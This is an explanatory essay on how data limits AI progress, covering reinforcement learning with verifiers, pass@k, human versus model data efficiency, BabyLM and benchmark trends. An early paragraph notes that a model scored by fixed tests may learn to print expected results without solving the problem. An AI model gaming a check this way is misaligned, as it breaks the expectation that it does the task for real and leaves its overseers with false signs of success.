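Here r is the score, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With four successes in 200 attempts, the mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so each correct attempt gets a weight of +7 and each wrong one −0.14. Training makes the tokens in attempts with positive weights more likely and the tokens in attempts with negative weights less likely. If this raises the success rate to 5 per cent, the next 200 attempts will contain about ten correct solutions, and learning speeds up.

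If all 200 attempts fail, every score equals the mean, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

| Success rate | Expected successes in 200 attempts | Chance of at least one | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | nearly 100% | 5 |
| 2% | 4 | 98% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 18% | 1,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.002 | 0.2% | 100,000 |

In the bottom row, one correct solution takes 500 million tokens on average. A model that had never read any mathematics would do far worse. Language models can learn from RL mainly because pretraining on human text already gives them some chance of success. Patel argues that developers need many expert demonstrations for the same reason.

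A verifier can also reward the wrong thing. If it checks only the final answer, it will reward a faulty argument that happens to reach the right number. If it runs a fixed set of tests on a program, the model may learn to print the expected results without solving the problem.

### Starting from nothing and starting from text

AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, starting from random moves. It played about 44 million games against itself in nine hours of training. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155 games and lost 6.

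AlphaZero avoided the problem of near-zero success because it played against itself, so its opponent was always as good as it was. Even when both sides played at random, some games ended in a win, which gave it something to learn from, and its opponent improved as it did. Most tasks have no such opponent, and a beginner who attempts an unsolved maths problem fails every time.

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported training a language model, R1-Zero, on problems with checkable answers, without giving it worked solutions to imitate. On a 2024 American school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the share of problems R1-Zero solved on the first attempt rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent during training. The model learned to write longer solutions and recheck its steps, although the scoring rewarded only correct answers in the required format.

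But R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3, which had already trained on about 15 trillion tokens, while AlphaZero started from random output. R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, since the verifier had no rule against that. DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples before the RL stage to produce the finished model, R1.

### Mathematical results in 2026

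People already knew the answers to all of R1's competition problems. In 2026, AI systems began to answer questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades.

| Date | Result | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of Erdős's 1946 conjecture on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart | One general-purpose OpenAI model |
| August | Proof that at least 67.2% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie where the Riemann hypothesis puts them, up from 41.6% | About 60 Claude agents, after 650 failed ideas; 31 million tokens of output |
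| September | Proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion can break down | About 10,000 OpenAI agents for 88 hours; 130 billion tokens of output |
| October | Refutation of the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses | An internal Anthropic model; two computer scientists wrote up and strengthened the proof |
| November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | One mathematician working with Claude; 17 million lines of computer-checked proof |

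The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, sets a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a proof of it in Lean. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checkers. The proof's 17 million lines are probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written, according to Kai Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In this small field, then, machine-written data has probably outgrown the human supply, and a checker can verify every line.

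The October result concerns the 3SUM problem, which is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and many researchers had assumed that no method could do substantially better. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. It has little practical use, since it saves less than 2 per cent of the steps for a list of a billion numbers, even ignoring overheads, but it disproves an assumption on which computer scientists had based many other results.

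These results show that a model trained on human text can go beyond what people have already worked out. They are weaker evidence that AI can do so alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had privately circulated a 900-page draft proof written without AI, which experts are still checking. In the August work on zeros, however, Anthropic says that the person giving the instructions was not a mathematician and mostly sent encouragement.

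### What developers have published about the training

The developers have published too little to show how much of this success came from RL. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that training of the internal model began on 28 August and that the agents switched to a further-trained version during the work, but it does not describe the training method. OpenAI (2026) attributed the May result to a new general-purpose reasoning model rather than a system trained specifically for mathematics.

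Anthropic is similarly brief. It lists public web pages, public and private datasets and synthetic data as the training material for Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time. For Claude Opus 5, it adds that "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" followed pretraining. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in this summary for the November model.

The role of RL is therefore an inference. It is a reasonable one, because models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where answers are easiest to check. TechSpot likewise links the Navier–Stokes proof to a growing effort to train on tasks with clear pass-or-fail results. But larger models, better pretraining data and thousands of agents working at once could each account for part of the gain.

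### New abilities or more reliable ones

In 2025, a group of researchers argued that RL mostly teaches a model to do reliably what it could already do occasionally. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters.

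| Model | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

RL made this model eight times better on a single attempt. But it also removed the rare approach that used to solve problem B, so the original model does better when both get 256 attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports this pattern across several model families, model sizes and RL methods. It concludes that the trained models' lines of reasoning were all already present in the original models.

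But high values of k can overstate the original model's ability. On a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing gives a pass@256 of about 23 per cent. Some of the original model's successes at high k may therefore be lucky guesses. This is less of a problem for programs that must pass many tests or proofs that a computer checks line by line.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a way around the limit. The researchers sampled many attempts to find problems that a model rarely or never solved. They gave it guidance from a teacher on those problems, then used RL to make the new approaches reliable. Both pass@1 and pass@256 improved for models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. This shows that training that includes RL can extend what a model can do, but not that RL can do so alone, because the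 teacher supplied outside guidance. The developer of the strongest model may have no better teacher to use.

The distinction between new abilities and more reliable ones matters less for long tasks, because greater reliability can make a previously infeasible task feasible. If a proof has 1,000 steps, a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete it about once in 2 × 10^22 attempts, which is far too many to run. A model that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time will succeed in 37 per cent of attempts, so in practice it can prove a theorem that the first model can't, even though the first model was capable of every step.

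### How much a score can teach

A pass-or-fail score carries very little information. If a model succeeds with probability p, the average information in one score, in bits, is:

H = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail score carries the most information, one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 2 per cent it carries 0.14 bits, so the scores for all 200 attempts in the earlier example carry about 28 bits. The model wrote the million tokens in those attempts itself, so only the scores are new to it. In ordinary text, a model with a loss of 2.1 receives about 3 bits from each token. By this measure, a million tokens of practice give the model about as much new information as nine tokens of fresh human writing.

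The comparison understates the value of RL, because much of the information in text is useless, such as which of two synonyms an author chose, while the score bears directly on whether the model can do the task. But the difference in information is so large that RL is still a poor way to acquire broad knowledge. A model could not realistically learn French vocabulary from a million tokens of guesses and 28 bits of feedback. RL works best on skills that a model can build from what it already knows.

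Developers can get more training signal from each attempt by scoring parts of it. A program can earn partial credit for passing seven tests out of ten, and an expert's marking scheme can give credit for a sound method. The proof checker Lean can identify the step at which a proof fails. Patel notes that the training algorithm GRPO still typically needs hundreds to thousands of attempts per task, whereas a student might work through a textbook problem once or twice.

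### The supply of hard tasks

A score carries the most information when a model solves a task only some of the time, so developers need tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model. As the model improves, it reliably solves more of the tasks in a fixed collection and learns less from them, even if the developer has enough compute to keep training.

Some kinds of task are in nearly unlimited supply. A program can multiply two large primes and give the model the product to factor, or delete a function from working software and use the existing tests to check the model's replacement. Mathematics written for people is also becoming easier to turn into a form a computer can check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Claude took about eleven days in August 2026 to produce a Lean version of the proof. By November, a newer model had done it in 30 hours,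 according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Useful tasks are harder to mass-produce than artificial ones. Someone who practises only factoring numbers does not learn to audit a company's accounts. Patel describes a separate effort for each skill, such as polishing Word documents, writing securities filings or drafting market research, with at least hundreds of experts for each. The supply of such tasks therefore depends partly on the cost of experts and environments.

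### Skills without a verifier

Forethought thinks the skills models learn through RL still transfer only to a limited extent. If practice in mathematics made models better at everything, developers would not need verifiers for other fields. But if transfer remains limited, automating AI research might require separate training data for most parts of the job, including choosing which experiments are worth running.

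Two tests in biology illustrate the difference. In one, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a set of RNA sequences with scores from an unnamed experiment and asked it to predict the scores of other sequences and design new high-scoring ones. The data was unpublished, so the model could not have seen it in training. On average it did better than three quarters of the 57 human specialists who had taken the test, and one of its eight attempts predicted scores better than any of them had.

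The other test was much more open-ended. Teams worked with Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer model, for up to 16 hours on biology research plans and wrote reports for expert graders. Most participants said they could not have finished without the model, and the graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating the novelty of a minor variation on existing work.

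A program can score an RNA prediction in seconds, but nobody can quickly judge whether a research plan is worthwhile. The results fit the idea that models are weakest on tasks without verifiers, although the tasks also differed in length and difficulty. A clean experiment would train two copies of a model, one with extra practice in mathematics and one without, then compare their research plans.

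Some results suggest wider transfer. The OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was built for general reasoning, and its proof applied advanced ideas from algebraic number theory to a question about dots on a page, which surprised specialists in both fields. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Yet both results are in fields that resemble the mathematics on which models can practise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding model, Mythos 5.1, reports better reasoning on new mathematical and scientific problems, but places it "well below the capability" of the company's own researchers and engineers.

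The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has a related weakness. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) recounts that Alpöge tried to produce a version people could read and stopped after more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Lean tests whether a proof is valid, but not whether it is clear or contains an idea that mathematicians can use elsewhere.

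### The human-quality ceiling

Forethought uses "human-quality ceiling" to mean the best training data that developers can readily get from human experts or from things people have built. A recording of a leading scientist designing an experiment would be at about this level, as would an environment in which a model must recreate a complex piece of real software.

Most improvements in data quality so far have brought training data closer to the level of the best human experts. Filtering removes the worst web pages, rewriting produces more text like the best pages, and developers now pay specialists instead of crowd workers. According to Forethought, OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. None of these methods can produce a demonstration better than the best expert could give, so a developer who wants one has to construct it by other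 means.

Forethought thinks this is harder but possible, because posing a problem and checking the answer is often easier than finding the answer. For example, anyone can list 1,000 cities and ask for a short route through all of them. It is then quick to measure which proposed route is shorter, even if nobody knows the shortest possible one. This kind of verifier isn't limited to human-level answers. Forethought notes that human experts already build environments that produce data above human level.

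A second method, iterated distillation and amplification, has a model spend a long time on a task and then trains it to produce the same result quickly. In the earlier example, a model with a 2 per cent success rate finds at least one solution in 98 per cent of cases when given 200 attempts and a verifier. Training on those solutions brings the success rate of its first attempts closer to 98 per cent. The improved model can then spend another 200 attempts on harder problems.

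Without a verifier, the model has to judge for itself which attempt is best. Extra thinking time may still help, since people find mistakes when they reread their work. But if the model's judgement is biased, each round of training strengthens the bias, as happened when Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on its own judgements.

Forethought expects progress to slow as models pass the human level and lose human examples to learn from, but it acknowledges that the effect may be small. In many areas, data quality has been approaching the human level for some time. If AI software has not improved more slowly in those areas, passing that level may matter less than it seems. Mathematics is the strongest evidence for this view, because progress sped up as models went past what people had proved. But mathematics also has the best verifiers, so other fields may not follow the same pattern.

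### The case that human data still sets the limit

A sceptic can accept all the results of 2026 and still argue that human data limits models outside the few fields where answers can be checked. On this view, RL finds only solutions close to what people have already written. The model learns ideas in pretraining and becomes faster and more accurate at combining them through practice, while a verifier identifies the combinations that work. In law, management or medicine, there is no easy way to verify answers, so a model can only imitate experts, and even that takes a great many examples.

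The details of the mathematical results give this argument some support. Claude's August result combined a series of recent papers on the zeros of the zeta function with a paper from 2000. The 3SUM algorithm adapts a known method for multiplying matrices. Unpublished notes from 2023 had already sketched the right approach to a set of closely related conjectures. Two publicly available Claude models refuted those conjectures in under half an hour each when they had the notes, and failed in three attempts each without them. The test was very small, but it suggests that a few pages of human notes can substantially raise a model's chance of success.

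A model that starts from human ideas is not limited to human results, provided there is a way to recognise a better result. Human mathematicians also build on earlier papers and still go beyond them. The internal Anthropic model found the 3SUM proof that specialists had missed, even though the main ingredients were available to them.

Outside mathematics, a person will often have to check the answers. An editor can recognise a better novel than any they could write, and a doctor can often see that a colleague's diagnosis explains symptoms they could not explain themselves. Training on such judgements could take a model past the best human performance, until experts can no longer tell which of two answers is better. After that, answers can be checked only by their outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers or a business plan makes money. Each outcome may take years and yields a single score.

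## How much data humans need by comparison

Doctors and managers also learn from slow, infrequent feedback, yet most become competent within a few years. Children learn to talk without reading the web. Brains obey the same physics as computers, so no law of nature requires trillions of tokens for general competence. This is the best reason to think that present methods cause the data shortage. How much it implies for AI depends on how much less data humans need than models do, and why.

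### Two hundred million tokens

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, that gives:

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words by age 18

Patel puts the total at about 200 million tokens and compares it with tens to hundreds of trillions for frontier models, "close to a million fold difference". The ratio reaches a million only at 200 trillion tokens. It is 50,000 at 10 trillion, and 165,000 for DeepSeek-V4, which used 33 trillion.

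The human figure is uncertain too. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023) says that children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words. Recordings of children under four suggest that they hear only a few million words a year from adults, which would make the gap between humans and language models several times wider.

These ratios also compare learners with different abilities. A frontier model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions in most academic fields, which no 18-year-old can do. By 2022, models were already better than people at predicting the next word. A fairer comparison would measure how much data each needs to learn the same skill.

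### Learning to drive

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance software, and Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 330 million hours for Tesla and 7 million for Waymo.

The teenager has also spent 16 years learning how objects move and how people behave. If all 93,000 or so waking hours count as practice, Tesla's total is about 3,600 times larger and Waymo's about 70 times larger. Patel estimates a gap of 1,000 to 10,000 times on this basis, which fits Tesla but not Waymo's road miles. But Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and neither company necessarily learns from every mile its cars drive. Both want a much safer driver than a teenager with 20 hours of practice.

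AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that the teenager's earlier life should count but thinks people still have an ability that AI lacks. No known algorithm could train on 18 years' worth of videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he argues, companies would have used it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla do now.

A possible reply is that the resulting model would be too large for a car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, while a brain has more than 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. Smaller models need more data, so the memory limit may explain much of the gap in driving, but a company could still demonstrate the method on a larger computer.

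### Did evolution do the pretraining?

Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, so a newborn might start with the equivalent of a pretrained model. Patel replies that the genome is too small to encode one, at 3 gigabytes compared with terabytes for a frontier model. The genome's information content is even smaller, at most 750 megabytes, because each of its roughly 3 billion base pairs is one of four kinds and so carries at most two bits. Storing even one bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take 12.5 terabytes, about 17,000 times as much.

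Genes therefore can't specify the strength of every connection, but they can specify how the brain learns, including its layout, its learning rules and what it finds rewarding. Patel thinks this is the closer analogy. Such inherited assumptions can save a lot of data while taking up little space. A convolutional network's built-in assumption, for example, takes only a few lines of code, but it saves the network from learning separately what a cat looks like in each corner of an image.

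Patel also points out that evolution can't explain why models need so much data after pretraining. AI developers hire hundreds of experts to teach a model a single office skill, while an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors.

### Do the senses make up the difference?

Children also see, hear and touch the world, and how much data this provides depends heavily on how it is counted. At 30 tokens per second, the rate Villalobos and colleagues used for video, 18 years of waking vision comes to about 11 billion tokens. Patel allows for tens to hundreds of billions from all the senses. Both figures are far below the number of tokens used to train a frontier model.

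Humans take in more data than language models if sensory input is counted in bits. Measurements in guinea pigs suggest that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. By age 12, that adds up to roughly 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. Much of it is redundant, since a child may look at the same wall for an hour, but nobody knows how much.

Patel objects that blind and deaf people reason as well as anyone else, so the sensory data they lack can't be what makes people intelligent. This is good evidence that no single sense is essential, but weaker evidence against the importance of sensory experience in general, because a blind child still hears, touches and moves, and a deaf child still sees.

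### Is the brain simply larger?

If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, a brain with 100 trillion synapses is about 20 times larger than a frontier model, which Patel puts at around 5 trillion parameters. But on the corrected Chinchilla constants, if a model has the best balance of size and training text, even an infinitely large model would need only about seven times less data to match its performance.

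The same formula predicts a loss of 3.74 for a brain-sized language model (100 trillion parameters) trained on a single pass over a childhood's worth of words (200 million tokens). Such a model would give the correct next token a probability of about 2 per cent on average, compared with 12 per cent for a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens. This is a huge extrapolation, but Kim and colleagues' best result with the standard recipe, on 200 million tokens of different text, was almost the same at 3.75. Size alone therefore doesn't enable present methods to learn from as little data as people do, although a synapse may do more than a parameter.

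### What people already know about a new game

Some people think most of the gap between humans and AI would disappear in a fair comparison. They say AI seems wasteful because it often starts with no knowledge, has to run on limited hardware, and rarely practises in a learned simulation of the world. Text has also been so cheap that developers had little reason to use less of it.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much prior knowledge helps people. They built a simple game where a character must collect a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. They then changed the game's appearance but not its structure, and recruited 120 new players for each version.

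| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Free space filled with textures that resemble platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Same textures, but every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide which blocks are real objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

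When all the cues were hidden, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. The true average time to finish is probably above 20 minutes, since many players gave up.

Dubey and colleagues also trained a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game. Hiding what objects were, where they were or how to use them made no significant difference, because the agent had no prior knowledge of these things. But it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. The agent used a convolutional network, which has a built-in assumption about visual similarity.

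Prior knowledge thus explains part of the human advantage, but how much is unclear. On the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the agent needed about 4 million, roughly 1,300 times as many. Hiding the cues in the larger game slowed people only elevenfold, but those players still knew that things fall down and that the left arrow moves a character left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the controls, they could barely finish the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

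Other experiments have given programs some of this knowledge. In 2021, Tsividis and colleagues wrote assumptions about objects, physics and goals into a program by hand, and it learned Atari-style games nearly as efficiently as people. In 2026, Lee et al. instead trained a language model on 160 million tokens of cellular automaton patterns before ordinary text. This helped later learning more than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of web text did, so at least some useful assumptions can come from data that no person wrote.

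### Practising inside a learned model

A program can also learn more from each experience by practising in a simulation. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, learns to predict how a game will respond to each action and uses those predictions to try out sequences of moves before choosing one. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports that after two hours of play per game, EfficientZero beat the human score in 14 of 26 games, and its mean and median scores were above the human level.

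Its successor also revisits old experience using its latest model of the game. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a median score of 1.29 after two hours, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. The system beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games, but its results were very uneven.

| Game | Human score | EfficientZero V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 8,503 | 61,810 |
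| Breakout | 31 | 400 |
| Freeway | 30 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100 |

The program does best when fast reactions earn frequent points. It does badly in games such as Private Eye, where a player must explore for a long time before earning any. People can guess which objects are worth investigating, and the experiments by Dubey and colleagues suggest that prior knowledge helps most with such guesses.

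Byrnes doubts that simulated practice makes the comparison with people any fairer. If AlphaZero had played nearly all of its games in a learned simulation, Byrnes would still count them as practice. A person who replays a memory mostly stops paying attention to the world, so people have no spare time for millions of imagined games. This is a good objection to calling EfficientZero's learning humanlike, but Byrnes accepts that such methods are useful to a developer with plenty of compute and little data.

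### Training on as many words as a child hears

BabyLM, an annual contest that began in 2023, tests language learning more directly. Entrants in its two main English tracks train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Since 2025, the rules have also limited the total number of words processed in training, including repeats, to ten times those amounts.

Language models don't seem to need trillions of words to learn common grammar. One of the main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) gives best scores of 81 per cent with 10 million words of training data and 86 per cent with 100 million, compared with nearly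 90 per cent for an individual person. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the small models were comparable to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

Rarer constructions are harder for these models, and one trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent on a test of them. Even with 50 million words, such models were hardly better than chance at forming questions. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children process syntax much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. The best BLiMP scores may also overstate how well the method works, because a third of the winning model's training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection that a much larger model wrote.

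Wilcox (2025) concludes from the first contest that models can learn robust grammatical generalisations from a human-scale dataset, though not yet in the way children do. The results support this better for common grammar than for rare constructions. Imitating a child's experience more closely has not consistently helped. Bazin and colleagues found no clear benefit from using speech addressed to children instead of Wikipedia, and ordering text from simple to complex has had little effect.

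Models trained on small amounts of text are weaker at common sense than at grammar. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten leading entries from the 10-million-word track. They scored between 36 and 41 per cent on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would score 37.5. Children learn such things largely by seeing and handling objects, so this is some evidence that the senses replace a lot of text. An AI system that did the research autonomously produced the top entry, which scored 42.25 overall, only slightly ahead of the best outside entry at 41.80.

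### Learning within a prompt

A trained model can learn a new task from its prompt without any change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a frontier model can often use an unfamiliar programming library correctly after reading its documentation once. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, usually needs many attempts at each task.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games launched in March 2026, tests this ability. The player sees a grid of colours and a set of allowed actions, and must work out the rules and the goal. Scores depend on how many actions the player uses compared with people new to the game. The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1 per cent at launch. By November, ARC Prize, which runs the test, listed a score of 100 per cent for GPT-6.2.

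Part of the improvement came from better memory during the game. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described large gains from letting a model keep its earlier reasoning and condense it when it grew too long. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions and use it to plan. This method combines prior knowledge with a learned simulation and worked without further training.

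According to R&D World, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels it completed, and about half as many on average. So AI can already learn some unfamiliar tasks from less experience than people need. But the test counts only actions in the game, not the large amount of computation the model used between them. The games are also much simpler than running a business or driving in traffic.

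In-context learning also depends on earlier training. Charpentier and colleagues found that it did not emerge reliably in BabyLM models, and they cite evidence that the necessary mechanisms develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 12 to 25 times Patel's estimate for a human childhood, though far less than a frontier model is trained on. A model also loses what it learns from a prompt when the session ends, unless the developer saves it or trains on it, whereas a person keeps much of what they learn and can build on it for years.

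### Possible in principle, at an unknown cost

Humans show that a physical system can acquire general skills from a few hundred million words and ordinary experience, so a shortage of public text is not a fundamental barrier to human-level ability. But we can't infer from this how or when AI will do the same, just as people could see from birds that heavier-than-air flight was possible for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane.

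It also leaves open how much compute is needed. Byrnes expects that an AI with human-level abilities could learn from scratch on hardware comparable to one gaming graphics card. But most known ways to save data, including ensembles, rewriting and simulated practice, use more computation per human-written token. A model with 100 trillion parameters that made one pass over 100 billion tokens of text and sensory data would need about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly an eighth of Grok 4's training compute. If it also had to rehearse that experience a thousand times, it would need more than 100 times Grok 4's training compute.

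Developers may not need to match human efficiency to build useful systems. A model trained on 33 trillion tokens is trained on as much text as 165,000 people read by adulthood, but the developer trains it only once and can then run any number of copies. Patel therefore thinks very inefficient training can still pay for itself on common office tasks. Inefficiency matters more for rare skills, where a developer may have only a few examples to train on.

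## How frontier AI has progressed as public text ran short

Frontier models still need far more data than people do, so a serious shortage of text should eventually slow progress. Some well-known AI figures said in late 2024 and early 2025 that the text had already run out. The models released since then provide a rough test of how running out would affect progress.

### The warnings and how they fared

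In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that pretraining in its current form would "unquestionably end". He argued that compute keeps growing but "we have but one internet", according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. The transcript in *Pre training Is Dead* also quotes him as saying "we've achieved peak data, and there will be no more". A month later Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, said that AI developers had used up the sum of human knowledge during 2024 and could add to it only with synthetic data.

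The claim that public text had run out was not literally true. DeepSeek-V3, released the same month as Sutskever's talk, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba's Qwen3, released four months later, was trained on 36 trillion. According to the better estimates, developers will have used all public text by around 2028.

But neither Sutskever nor Musk predicted that AI would stop improving. Sutskever expected AI agents, reasoning models and synthetic data to drive progress in place of more and more web text, and that was a good forecast. The more pessimistic reading, that AI progress as a whole was about to level off, came mostly from commentators, and the later record contradicts it.

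### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

A single test is a poor guide to several years of progress, because the best models soon score close to 100 per cent. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests, or benchmarks, into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which adapts a technique for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness k, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score is:

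score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

A program finds the values of C, D and k that best fit all the known results at once. The table shows how this works for two invented benchmarks, with difficulties of 130 and 160 and a steepness of 0.2.

| Model's capability | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 150 | 98% | 12% |
| 170 | nearly 100% | 88% |

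The second and third models score almost the same on the easy benchmark but differ more on the hard one. As long as enough models take overlapping sets of tests, the index can compare models that have no test in common.

The index's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) to 150. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

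Developers can inflate their scores by training for particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more. A model's score can also change after its release, because each new result changes the fit used to calculate all the scores.

### Faster progress since September 2024

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers train them to do this largely with reinforcement learning. Since then, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Among models without this training, the best score rose by only 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. If the old conversion still held, 14 points a year would mean the time horizon grows about sevenfold a year.

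The change of pace doesn't depend much on how one fits the trend. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the break at April 2024, with scores rising about 8 points a year before it and 15 after, and found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. The scores in that analysis go back to December 2021, and the earliest are very uncertain.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored a record 174. Epoch AI's trend, fitted to models released up to June, gave an expected score of 168 for that week, with a 90 per cent interval from 164 to 174, so the newest model is at the top of the expected range. Some of the six-point difference may come from revisions to scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, but by November its score was 169.

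### Gains without more text

The strongest developers keep their token counts secret, so a faster rise in scores could still have come from more training text. Models with published counts are better evidence of whether it did.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because R1 started from the same pretrained model as V3 and differed mainly in its reinforcement learning. V3 scored 133.1, and R1, released less than a month later, scored 139.7. This 6.6-point gain equals more than a year of progress at the older rate of 6 points a year, and it did not require a new pretraining run.

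The table matches Epoch AI's scores to the token counts of several open-weight models.

| Model | Year | Training tokens (trillions) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 15 | 122.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 15 | 133.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2025 | 36 | 139.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 16 | 140.6 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 28.5 | 146.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 | 149.2 |

Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 all trained on about the same number of tokens, yet Kimi K2 scored 18 points higher than Llama 3 70B, which came out 15 months earlier. Compute doesn't explain the gain either, because Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. By the estimate C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters used per token and D is the number of training tokens, its pretraining took about half as much compute as Llama's.

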